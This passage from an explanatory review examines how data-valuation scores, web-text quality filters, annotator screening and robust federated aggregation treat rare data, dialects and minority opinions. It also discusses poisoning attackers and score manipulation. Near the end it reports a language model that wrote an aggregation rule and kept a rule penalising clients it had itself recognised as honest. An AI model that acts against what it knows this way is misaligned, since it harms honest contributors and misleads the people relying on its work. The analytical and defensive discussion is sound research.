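Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, studied the scores of individual records rather than whole clients. They used nine public tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, diabetes and software defects. They scored each training record by its effect on a model's accuracy, mainly using leave-one-out and two approximations of the Shapley value.

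In one dataset, the model predicts whether a climate simulation will finish or crash, and 91.3% of the simulations finished. Both Shapley approximations gave lower values to the crashes than to the successes. A developer who removes the lowest-valued records therefore removes proportionally more crashes, which were already rare. Across the nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% of records made the classes less balanced in most cases. Removing high-valued records generally did not.

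Unlike the omitted client's photographs, the crashes are in the reference, but accuracy counts them only as often as they occur. If crashes make up 8.7% of the test cases as well, a model that never predicts a crash is right 91.3% of the time. A record that helps the model recognise crashes can improve accuracy only on that 8.7%, and it may cause false alarms on the rest. In mixture notation, the rare class has a weight λ of 0.087. Such a low weight is a milder form of omission, and its effect on scores can look just like that of a poor scoring rule.

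Naggita and LaChance's comparison of methods shows that the choice of valuation rule also matters. They scored the climate data again with a class-wise version of the Shapley value, which separates a record's effect on its own class from its effect on the others. The two classes then had similar values, and removing low-valued or high-valued records left the balance roughly unchanged. Under leave-one-out, removing high-valued records rather than low-valued ones made the classes less balanced, which suggests that this rule ranked many of the crashes highly. The Maverick in the trousers example also does better under leave-one-out, though the reasons may differ in a dataset with hundreds of overlapping records.

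The results for groups of people are less consistent. In a dataset on contraceptive choice, one of the Shapley approximations often gave lower values to the records of people with many children, who were a small group. In German credit data, removing records with low Shapley values tended to reduce the already small share of women, while using leave-one-out values had a weaker effect. But when Naggita and LaChance repeated the credit analysis under many conditions, the effects on the representation of sexes and age groups varied widely. Removing records usually did not improve equalised odds, a fairness measure that compares a model's error rates between groups.

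So the evidence that these methods undervalue rare classes is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue minorities. If a small demographic group's records are much like everyone else's, there is no reason to expect them to get low scores. A developer also can't rely on a method that protects rare classes to protect small demographic groups, because Naggita and LaChance found that the class-wise Shapley value could still give different groups clearly different values.

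### When a client's accuracy counts as data quality

A server can avoid comparing coalitions by testing each client's model separately. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) run each model on the server's own test set and use its accuracy as an indicator of the quality of the client's dataset. They rescale the accuracies so that the best client gets a Quality Score of 1 and the worst gets 0.

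To validate the Quality Score, Tsai and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 500 images, either of handwritten digits or from CIFAR-10. The first ten clients had images from one class, the next ten from two, and so on up to all ten classes. Scores rose with the number of classes, apart from a dip on CIFAR-10 that went away when each client had 1,000 images. In a second experiment, every client had all the classes, but the share of wrong labels rose from zero in the first ten clients to 90% in the last ten. Scores fell as the share of wrong labels rose. Tsai and colleagues conclude that both experiments confirm that the score measures dataset quality effectively.

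The first experiment doesn't support that conclusion. A model trained on images from only three of the ten classes will almost never name the other seven, so it can get at most about 30% right on a test where all ten are equally common, even if every one of its training labels is correct. The score therefore measures how well one client's model does alone on the server's test, which would make sense if the server planned to use only that model. In federated learning the server combines the clients' models, and a client with three classes may have exactly the examples that the others lack.

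Another of Tsai and colleagues' own experiments supports the same point. Ninety of 100 clients had evenly mixed data, and the other ten had images from only two, four or seven classes. The server either chose clients at random from all 100 or excluded those ten. Excluding them made the final model less accurate on both image sets, although training stabilised in fewer rounds. A server that dropped clients with low Quality Scores would tend to exclude the same kind of client.

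Excluding clients with wrong labels, by contrast, could make the model much better. In that experiment, 80% of the clients had shifted labels, so that a picture of one digit carried the label of the next. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish clients with few classes from clients with wrong labels. Their selection method nevertheless gives quality priority over equal participation when Quality Scores vary widely. They justify this by arguing that mislabelled samples provide no benefit, but concede that it may be the wrong choice if the variation comes from clients with few classes.

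*FedCCEA* (Shyn, Kim and Kim, 2021), an early paper on contribution scores, had already listed both clients with very biased samples and clients with noisy labels as examples of participants who may disturb the training of the shared model. These researchers too measured accuracy on a test set owned by the server.

These experiments include no clients who honestly disagree with the others about the right answer, as Group B's raters do when they mostly reject the frank answer about a prognosis. A client with pictures from three classes, or a Maverick with all the pictures of trousers, agrees with everyone else about what each picture shows. Clients with shifted labels do give different answers for the same pictures, but the experimenters made those answers wrong on purpose. The experiments can show that a score penalises rare data, but the penalty for a minority opinion could be larger, because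 training on such opinions makes the model worse at predicting the majority's.

### Technical choices that move scores

Some changes in scores don't depend on who is in the validation set. Diehl and Wilson used five public datasets to measure how much an evaluator can shift scores by varying only the scoring rule, while keeping the test set and the final model fixed. In one test, they gave coalitions below a cut-off size the same utility as no data, with cut-offs of up to a tenth of the dataset.

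They measured each record's payout in average shares, where one share is the total payout divided by the number of records. In a credit dataset, the median record gained about five average shares when they switched from its worst cut-off to its best, and some gained as many as 15. These figures show how much a biased evaluator could change a chosen record's payout by picking the cut-off, though no single cut-off is best for every record.

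The rankings also changed. Diehl and Wilson imagined a developer who discards the lowest-valued 10% of records. Depending on the dataset and on which part of the rule they varied, between 2% and 5% of all records were discarded under some versions of the rule and kept under others. That is equivalent to between a fifth and a half of the number the developer discards. Leave-one-out is unaffected by the treatment of small coalitions because it never uses them.

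These results do not show that unusual contributors suffer more than others. Diehl and Wilson measured single records and randomly chosen groups, and found that an evaluator could favour a group as a whole without some members' gains cancelling others' losses. The same method would work for or against a minority, but only if the evaluator chose to use it that way.

Preparing the data can also change the scores. Naggita and LaChance deleted between 1% and 30% of the entries in their tables, then used twelve common methods to fill the gaps or remove the affected rows or columns. Even records with no missing entries changed value depending on the method. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In one comparison τ was 0.32, so two records picked at random kept their order only about two times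 in three.

The evidence that the rankings are unstable is that τ was far below 1. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but a significant τ shows only that two rankings are related. They argue that such scores are unsuitable for setting prices, partly because a buyer who controls how the data is prepared could use that control to push prices down.

In federated learning, the server also has to choose how to combine the clients' models. Pejo and colleagues compared FedAvg with four alternatives, using CIFAR-10, five clients and ten repetitions. They scored each client with a fast approximation of the Shapley value and with the adaptive-weighting score, which compares the direction of the client's update with that of the combined update. They rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1.

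The tables show little distortion of scores for the two methods designed to handle differences between clients, although the abstract describes the distortion as substantial. When one client held 51.1% of the data, its adaptive-weighting score was 0.556 with all three ways of combining the models. Some differences were statistically significant, but only because this score varies so little between repetitions that a change in the third decimal place is detectable. The Shapley scores moved more, but varied so much between repetitions that the tests mostly found no reliable difference. They stayed close to 0.2 for every client, however much data it had. By Huang and colleagues' definition of fairness, adaptive weighting would therefore look much better than the Shapley value, mainly because it gives higher scores to clients with more data.

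The change was larger when some clients had wrong labels and the server used Krum, a defence against sabotage that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Pejo and colleagues gave the first client correct labels and replaced a growing share of the other clients' labels at random.

| Share of labels replaced | Adaptive weighting with FedAvg | Adaptive weighting with Krum | Shapley approximation with FedAvg |
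|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.218 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.189 |

With FedAvg, adaptive weighting ranks the clients correctly. With Krum, the client whose labels are all correct comes last. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum works poorly when nearly every client has some bad data. Adaptive weighting probably adds to the problem, because under Krum the combined update is a single client's update. So in this case, using Krum for security also changed the standard by which the server scored every client. The Shapley approximation follows no clear order even with FedAvg, and the differences between clients are within the variation between repetitions. At least in this small test, it could not reliably identify a client with entirely random labels.

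Noise in the validation set has a more regular effect: it shrinks Shapley values towards zero. Shen and colleagues, who showed this on credit records, also tested five other real datasets, including newsgroup posts converted into lists of numbers. They traced the shrinkage to two effects of noise. It mainly narrows the spread of the training records' values for validation cases near the boundary between two classes, and mainly reduces the number of records with a positive value for cases far from any boundary. This need not hurt unusual contributors more than others, but an evaluator who discards every record with a negative score would discard more records after adding noise, for instance to protect the privacy of the people in the validation set.

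The choice of performance measure is less of a technical accident, because it reflects what the evaluator wants from the model. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored the same clients on four properties of the shared model: accuracy, stability when the inputs contain random noise, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and demographic parity, meaning that the model gives a certain answer equally often inside and outside a sensitive group. The experiments covered photographs, a table of personal records and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients. Scores on the four measures were uncorrelated. Some clients who were very valuable for accuracy made no difference to demographic parity or the other properties, or even made them worse. A server that rewarded clients for accuracy alone would reward these ones most.

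## Reference texts and reference answers: how writers and annotators are judged

Most people whose work goes into a language model never get a contribution score. A developer copies their web pages from a public archive, or pays them to label chatbot answers, and then decides what to keep, often based on how closely the work matches some reference material. If the match is poor, the developer leaves the work out of the training data.

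### How resemblance came to mean quality

Much of the web is boilerplate, computer code, spam or pornography, so developers filter it before training. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse a popular method. The developer picks a small set of trusted texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the top fraction, often 10%. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of both kinds of text, would give page x the score

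s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) measure how common such pages are in the reference texts and on the web. Suppose biographies make up 4% of the reference and 1% of the web. They score 0.8. Recipes that make up 0.1% of the reference and 0.9% of the web score 0.1. It makes no difference to the calculation whether the biographies are accurate or the recipes work.

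Developers nevertheless call this number a quality score. This assumes that the features that make the reference texts good are also the ones that set them apart from the web. People check Wikipedia more carefully than most web pages, but it also differs from them in its subjects, its formality and its lack of "I" and "you". A classifier can use any of these differences.

The usual defence of filtering is that it works. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text filtered with various references, and stricter filtering generally raised their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With some references, however, models trained on strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the reference texts themselves than models trained on unfiltered text. One reason is that the formula can give a page a high score just for being unlike the rest of the web. The researchers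 conclude that the method helps mainly by removing bad pages.

They also tested whether the score measures quality. If one text collection is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the messy text better than a model trained on the messy text. This was true when they deliberately mixed clean and dirty documents but not when the filter ranked the collections, which suggested to them that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

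Better benchmark results are a good reason to use a filter, but they depend on which benchmark is chosen. The best results on ARC-Easy came from using ARC-Easy itself as the reference. A developer who justifies a filter by its benchmark results still has to explain why the benchmark's questions represent the model's intended use.

### Whose pages the early filters removed

OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit as the reference. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. They then compared each school's average score with data on the school and its area.

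Other things being equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Each doubling of local house prices added 1 point, as did each 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. These effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

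Schools in richer areas may also produce better-edited newspapers, and nobody independently rated the articles. But a low score is weak evidence of bad writing, because the filter did poorly when Gururangan and colleagues compared it with outside standards on other texts. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. For essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between its scores and examiners' marks was only 0.12, and the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did.

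For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted occupations and locations from what the owners wrote about themselves, and ran ten filters on a page from each site. Removing the 10% of pages that scored lowest on a version of the GPT-3 filter removed a third of the home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of the news correspondents' pages remained. A filter meant to keep English text was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed languages.

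Some of the results did not favour the powerful. Individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with how its pages scored. Many of the low-scoring pages were shop listings with little prose, and a developer may have good reason to drop them.

### Current filters

Some newer filters use reference answers instead of reference texts. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, developers had a language model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using written criteria. They then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, so the filter's standard is the written criteria as that one model applied them.

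Style still affects the result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers showed larger rises. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual cut-off of 3. Rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, so part of the rise may be deserved. But when three people rated each of 100 pages using the same criteria as a language model, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The study chose pages whose scores changed a lot with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

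African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. An educational filter will drop casual writing of every kind, so this fall doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. They therefore also ran 16 filters on web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the other three had Wikipedia in their reference texts, even though Wikipedia is often written in the English associated with white Americans.

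The main weakness of this comparison is how the researchers identified the dialect. They chose texts that a classifier built for Twitter posts gave at least a 0.8 probability of being in the dialect. When native speakers checked texts from another web collection, they found features of African American Language in less than a third of those that scored this high. Many of the documents the classifier picked out were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the texts in the filter test were similar, some of the removals were justified. The native speakers also found that a list of blocked words, which disproportionately removes African American Language, had removed many texts they considered inappropriate or stereotyping.

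Developers are now extending English standards to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about five million documents into English and scored the translations with English classifiers in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They then trained a classifier to predict those scores from the original text. The classifier covers more than 100 languages, and they kept the top-scoring 10% in each.

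To check for cultural bias, the researchers compared the resulting models with models trained on data from a filter built with multilingual references. Average accuracy on questions about different cultures was almost the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%. The new filter did worse on questions about France and Japan and better on those about China and Brazil. Because both sets of models were trained on filtered text, this comparison can show whether translating the standard adds bias, but not what filtering itself removes. A more informative comparison for that purpose used small models trained from scratch, which answered 29.1% of questions about regional knowledge correctly with the new filter and 28.2% with no quality filter. There is therefore no sign that filtering harmed this kind of knowledge.

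Keeping a fixed share of each language stops languages from competing, but the right share may vary. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping 15% of French text instead of 10% raised the model's benchmark score from 40.64% to 42.09%. *propella-1* (2026), a study of document properties in six European languages, concludes that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. Adjusting the share or threshold for each language doesn't help a dialect or region whose pages rank low within its own language.

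### What filtering gains

Quality filtering helps developers with limited data or computing power. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. Quality filters are less useful for removing abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested them and found that most toxic text got through.

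The advantage of filtering may disappear with enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, even though the test texts included FineWeb-Edu. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that dropping the filter could improve results at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. Below that, a developer can justify a filter because it saves computing power, but that doesn't make the discarded pages worthless.

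### Gold questions and majority answers

Some raters click without reading, so people who commission ratings check their work. A common check is to mix in gold questions, whose answers the requester has already decided, and remove raters who get too many wrong. Another is to measure how often a rater agrees with the majority. Both are sensible when a question has one clear answer, such as whether a message contains a phone number.

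They can fail badly on questions of value. Suppose the requester asks ten gold questions like the one about telling a dying patient the prognosis, sets "yes" as the answer to each, and requires seven matches. If a rater's answers are independent of each other, groups A and B and people who don't read the questions have the following chances of passing.

| Rater | Chance of matching each answer | Chance of passing |
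|---|---|---|
| Honest, from group A | 0.9 | 98.7% |
| Honest, from group B | 0.2 | 0.09% |
| Clicks at random | 0.5 | 17.2% |
| Always clicks "yes" | 1 | 100% |

A random clicker is about 200 times as likely as an honest rater from B to pass. Using the majority answer as the standard gives the same result whenever most raters say yes, as they would if there were three raters from A for every one from B.

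Some methods reduce a rater's weight instead of removing the rater. Nguyen and Nguyen train a small model on each annotator's labels and estimate how well it suits the buyer's gold validation set. The annotator's weight in training then rises exponentially with that estimate. Nguyen and Nguyen describe differences in annotators' labels as quality and noise, so with a gold set from group A, group B's honest labels would get less weight.

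In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of screening on real raters. They considered 22 datasets but found only two that still had the labels of known spammers and enough ratings per question. One contained safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the other was a survey of online workers. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters, respectively. They tried three standard ways of finding unreliable raters, all based only on the labels the raters gave.

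The methods for detecting spammers worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from the genuine raters' average, because the methods were often removing people who disagreed. On the survey, no method classified raters more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The recognisable spammers tended to give the same answer repeatedly, but the methods were better at catching random clicking.

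That last finding is partly built into the safety data. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who collected those ratings for *DICES Dataset*, had flagged 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Some raters who clicked at random but took their time may have remained among those treated as genuine. This objection applies less to the damage from removing too many people, because that also appeared in the survey data.

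### When disagreement follows group membership

Screening by agreement affects groups unequally if their members rate differently. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. The raters scored how harmful they found images generated from 1,000 prompts, and each image received 20 to 30 ratings. After adjusting for other differences, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

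These shifts are small, and the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier safety raters disagreed. Still, some groups were much more cohesive than others. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders, while the ratio was close to 1 for East Asian and Latino raters as a whole. An agreement test would therefore mostly remove individual dissenters, but it could also weaken a view that one group consistently holds.

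*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports a similar mixture in four datasets on toxicity and hate speech. Raters' gender and race significantly affected their labels, but some of the polarisation could not be attributed to any possible grouping of the raters. A developer who keeps only group averages would lose that part of the disagreement.

Aroyo and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues both publish individual ratings with the raters' demographic details instead of one label per item. Rastogi and colleagues excluded raters who failed attention checks from their main results but kept them in the published data so that others can apply a different rule. Users of such data still have to choose how much weight to give each group. Because the 30 groups are about equal in size, a plain average gives each a weight of roughly 1/30, whatever its share of the population.

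### Evidence that a filter removes valid data

Unequal removal rates alone don't show that a filter is unfair to a group. Suppose a filter removes 20% of group A's pages and 40% of group B's. If those are also the shares of spam in each group, the filter may have removed only spam. If spam makes up 20% of both, the filter has removed at least a quarter of B's valid pages. Telling these cases apart requires comparing removal rates among valid pages only. Someone other than the filter's designer must decide which pages are valid, preferably readers who know the group's language and don't know which pages the filter kept. Neither the school-newspaper study nor *AboutMe* had such judgements.

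Auditing a filter also requires reliable information about who wrote the pages. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) provide region labels for 7.9 billion web documents, which could help an auditor see which regions' pages a filter removes. But the labels come from web addresses, and even the most confident ones matched the region declared on the page only 41% of the time. The researchers warn against using the labels to identify an author's location or culture.

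One way to check rejected annotators is to give them questions with indisputable answers and ask them some of the disputed questions again later. Those who get the first set right and repeat their minority answers are probably giving real opinions. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses simulated annotators to show that standard reliability models can give poor ratings to good annotators who systematically disagree.

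A developer can also put the removed data back, retrain the model and test it on new material from the group. An improvement would suggest that the filter had discarded something useful. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found that large models improved even when the added pages had their words in random order, so the experiment needs a control to show that the restored pages help more than the same amount of scrambled text.

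## Telling difference from low quality, and scoring without one party's test set

A contributor's data can score badly for at least five reasons. The data may contain random errors, such as labels from people who click without reading. It may be systematically wrong about a fact, as when a scanner adds the same shadow to every image. It may be correct but rare. It may express a different value judgment, like group B's answers about a dying patient's prognosis. Or the contributor may be trying to damage the model. An evaluator would want to discard the random labels, have the scanner repaired, look for more of the rare data and exclude the malicious contributor. The right response to a different value judgment depends on whom the model is for.

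A client's score can also be low because another client manipulated it. Pejo and colleagues designed an attack in which one client alters its own update to lower a chosen rival's score while leaving the model's performance largely intact. The attack worked in a variety of settings.

### Why distance alone cannot identify an error

Many scores, including some of those that decide who stays in a project, come down to a distance from a reference. The argument that such scores can't separate error from difference has two premises and a conclusion:

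1. The evaluator sees only how far a contributor's data lies from the reference.
2. In the Huber model, where the data mixes a "true" distribution with an "outlier" one, the two can trade places without any change in the data.
3. So the distance cannot show which of the two is wrong.

Suppose four vendors sell ratings of the frank answer about the prognosis, and half the ratings in each dataset are "yes". The first vendor hired people who click at random. The second hired raters from group A, but a software fault swapped the "yes" and "no" buttons for half of them. The third hired honest people, three from A for every four from B. The fourth hired raters from A and changed four of every nine "yes" ratings to "no" to harm the model. By the distance measure used earlier for ratings, all four datasets are 0.57 from A's ratings and 0.42 from B's.

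Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. One could reject the second premise by assuming that outliers make up less than half of the data. Xu and colleagues don't assume this, since they allow any share below 100%. The assumption is reasonable for typing errors, which most people make only occasionally, but for values it amounts to defining the more common view as the true one.

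When several groups contribute data, one could instead look for what their data has in common. If each clinic's scanner has different faults, the features that all the scans share probably come from the patients. This fails if the clinics bought the same faulty scanner.

The first premise is easier to attack, because an evaluator can usually learn more than a distance. Repeating disputed questions and adding ones with indisputable answers, the two checks suggested earlier for rejected annotators, already separate most of the vendors.

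| Vendor's raters | Share of "yes" | Same question asked again | Question with an indisputable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clickers | 50% | Half of the answers change | Half of the answers are wrong |
| From A, half with swapped buttons | 50% | Answers stay the same | Half of the raters are always wrong |
| Honest, from A and B | 50% | Answers stay the same | Answers are right |
| From A, with altered ratings | 50% | Same, if the vendor alters them consistently | Right, if the vendor leaves these alone |

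The table is based on the assumption that honest raters have settled opinions. But people waver on hard questions, so an evaluator should compare a rater's changes of mind with those of people known to be careful. Even then, the evaluator can't use these checks to distinguish a competent saboteur from an honest minority.

Asking raters for their reasons can help show whether a rating rests on a value judgment or a factual claim, which the rating alone doesn't reveal. Two raters might both reject the frank answer, one because the family should decide how to break such news, and the other because they believe patients die sooner if they hear the prognosis. Medical evidence could support or undermine the second reason, but the first is a value judgment. Many real opinions mix the two, and reasons are easy to invent, particularly for a vendor who can have a language model write them.

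### A clinic, a dialect and a saboteur

Suppose one clinic treats a rare disease and another has a faulty scanner. Both send a federated-learning server updates unlike anyone else's, and the server has no access to the scans. But each clinic can rescan a few patients on a different machine. The unusual features will still appear in the first clinic's new scans but not in the second's. A tissue sample can also confirm the diagnosis without relying on any scanner.

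Another test is to retrain the model with the clinic's data and try it on patients with the same disease elsewhere. The model should improve if the data show genuine cases of the disease, but not if they only show the effects of one broken scanner. For a very rare disease, there may be too few patients to tell. Both explanations can also be true, since a clinic for rare diseases can have a faulty scanner, so checking only whether the disease is real is not enough.

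To tell dialect from misspelling, an evaluator can ask whether fluent readers from the writer's own community would correct the text. They would leave "she be working" alone, because in African American Language it follows a rule: it means that she works regularly, not that she is working at the moment. Spelling is a convention too, and the same readers would correct "definately". Internal consistency is weaker evidence. It helps to rule out random typing errors, but people who write "definately" tend to do so every time. A text in dialect can also contain misspellings, so the evaluator needs readers who can recognise both.

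A saboteur who claims to belong to a minority group is harder to detect, because a careful one can imitate every sign of honesty. The evaluator can independently recruit other members of that group. If their answers resemble the suspect's, the claim becomes more credible. A saboteur could submit exactly what honest members would, but the only harm would then be to give the group's view too much weight. A cap on each contributor's weight can limit this.

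A saboteur may also avoid looking unusual, for instance by supplying good data except for a few cases that plant a hidden fault. A small distance from the reference is therefore weak evidence of honesty. When pay depends on scores, even contributors who don't want to harm the model have a reason to cheat. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that clients could raise their Shapley values by up to 210% by misreporting their data.

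### Automatic defences

A server with thousands of clients can't investigate each one, so engineers have developed robust aggregation, which automatically drops or shrinks suspicious updates. Krum assumes that κ of the K clients may be attackers. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the K − κ − 2 nearest other updates, then adopts the single update with the smallest total. Zeno scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on a trusted dataset, minus a penalty for the update's size, and averages the K − κ updates with the highest scores.

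Suppose seven clients hold group A's ratings and three hold group B's, and the server allows for three attackers. A's ratings move the model by +0.4 and B's by −0.3. Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest total. Each A update has six identical ones, so its total is 0. Each B update has only two, so its other three neighbours come from A and its total is 3 × 0.7², or 1.47. Krum therefore adopts A's update and moves the model from 0.5 to 0.9, while averaging would move it to 0.69. B's expected loss is 0.65 with Krum and 0.40 with averaging.

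Krum would do the same if the three clients were attackers who had sent −0.3. Zeno would also drop all three of B's clients if its trusted dataset came from A. If the dataset came from B, Zeno would keep them and drop three of A's clients.

Pejo and colleagues write that no robust method is a complete solution, especially when clients' data differs. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) measured this limitation in *FedReason*. They divided CIFAR-10's photographs unevenly among ten clients and compared several methods with and without three attackers. The attackers either reversed their updates and tripled them, or trained on wrong labels. For each model parameter, the median method takes the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean drops the extremes and averages the rest. In FLTrust, the server trains its own update on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight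 to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

| Method | Accuracy with no attackers | With reversed updates | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |

Krum did much better than plain averaging (FedAvg) against reversed updates, which reduced FedAvg to chance level. Without attackers, Krum scored more than 30 points below FedAvg because it discards nine clients' updates in every round. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all did worse than FedAvg against wrong labels. These methods assume that honest updates resemble one another, but the honest updates here did not. The figures are averages of only two or three runs, though most of the gaps are large.

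FLTrust does well in every column. Its trusted dataset had 500 correctly labelled images, split equally among the classes, so the reference still represented clients with unusual classes. FLTrust is a good solution when someone can assemble such a set and nobody disputes the labels. For the question about the prognosis, choosing the labels for the trusted set would settle the dispute in advance.

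Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also tried having a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspect the clients' updates and write the aggregation rule as a short program. In one run with reversed updates, a standard check that compared each client with the average of the others flagged all seven honest clients, because the three attackers' updates were so large that they dominated every average. The language model detected this, compared clients in pairs instead, and excluded only the three attackers.

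It was less successful in a run with no attackers. Its program cut a client's weight to a fifth if the client's update repeatedly pointed away from everyone else's, and this rule penalized two honest clients with unusual mixes of classes. About a third of the way through, the language model described one of them as "the honest single-class-9 holder" but kept the rule. It is unclear how much this reduced accuracy. In another run, its program excluded two honest clients whose devices could train only a half-width version of the network. The half-width model finished at 53.8%, compared with 79.1% in a second run.

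Trusted data can help distinguish the two kinds of unusual client. In one run with wrong labels, the attackers' models scored between 5.6% and 13.4% on the trusted images, while an honest client with a skewed set of classes scored 37.6%. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) records each client's error on every case, since two models with the same accuracy can fail on different cases. But it multiplies the resulting score by another that falls as a client's way of deciding moves away from the other clients', so the second score again uses the majority as the reference.

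### Using everyone's data as the reference

If no single party's test set is acceptable, the contributors' own data could serve instead. Xu and colleagues propose an equal mixture of all the vendors' distributions and defend it with a two-player game. The evaluator picks a position in a list of n vendors, hoping to find one close to the truth, and an imaginary opponent orders the list. If the evaluator picks each position with probability 1/n, the expected distance from the truth is the vendors' average, whatever the order. No other strategy does better when the opponent shuffles the list at random, so the uniform strategy is the best one in the worst case.

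This game is about choosing a single vendor at random, whereas the proposed reference combines all of them. Xu and colleagues consider the corresponding game over mixtures much harder to analyse, partly because they think their distance, the MMD, may not be convex. A distance is convex if a mixture is never further from the truth than its parts are on average. The MMD is convex because it is an ordinary distance between average positions, so the result carries over to mixtures. If a set of unequal weights is assigned to the vendors in every possible order, the resulting mixtures average to the equal mixture. By convexity, at least one of them must be at least as far from the truth as the equal mixture.

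The guarantee is for an evaluator who doesn't know which vendor is which. It doesn't protect the evaluator if most vendors are wrong, or just alike. With one vendor for A and one for B, the equal mixture has 55% "yes" ratings and both vendors have a value of −0.49. If A's owner divides the same data among four companies, the mixture rises to 76%. Each of A's companies then has a value of −0.20 and B's vendor has −0.79, although nobody has changed a rating. An evaluator could count owners instead of companies, but would then be choosing which groups get equal weight.

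Xu and colleagues prove that replacing the true distribution with the mixture changes a vendor's value by no more than the distance between the two. They also tested how well vendors' values correlated with the performance of models trained on their data. When the reference was a sample from the designated true distribution, the correlations in four tests ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. With the equal mixture they ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, a moderate loss. In one of the tests, the correlation for a class-wise Shapley method fell from 0.89 to −0.87, so it ranked the vendors almost backwards. Xu and colleagues explain that this method depends on labels, which the mixture doesn't reliably supply.

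*Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a Wasserstein barycentre instead of a mixture. The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of cases needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how many cases move and how far. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest total distance to all the contributors' distributions. Li and colleagues prefer it because it captures the geometry of the data better, and because calculating a mixture could expose clients' data. In their method, the server and the clients exchange only intermediate distributions.

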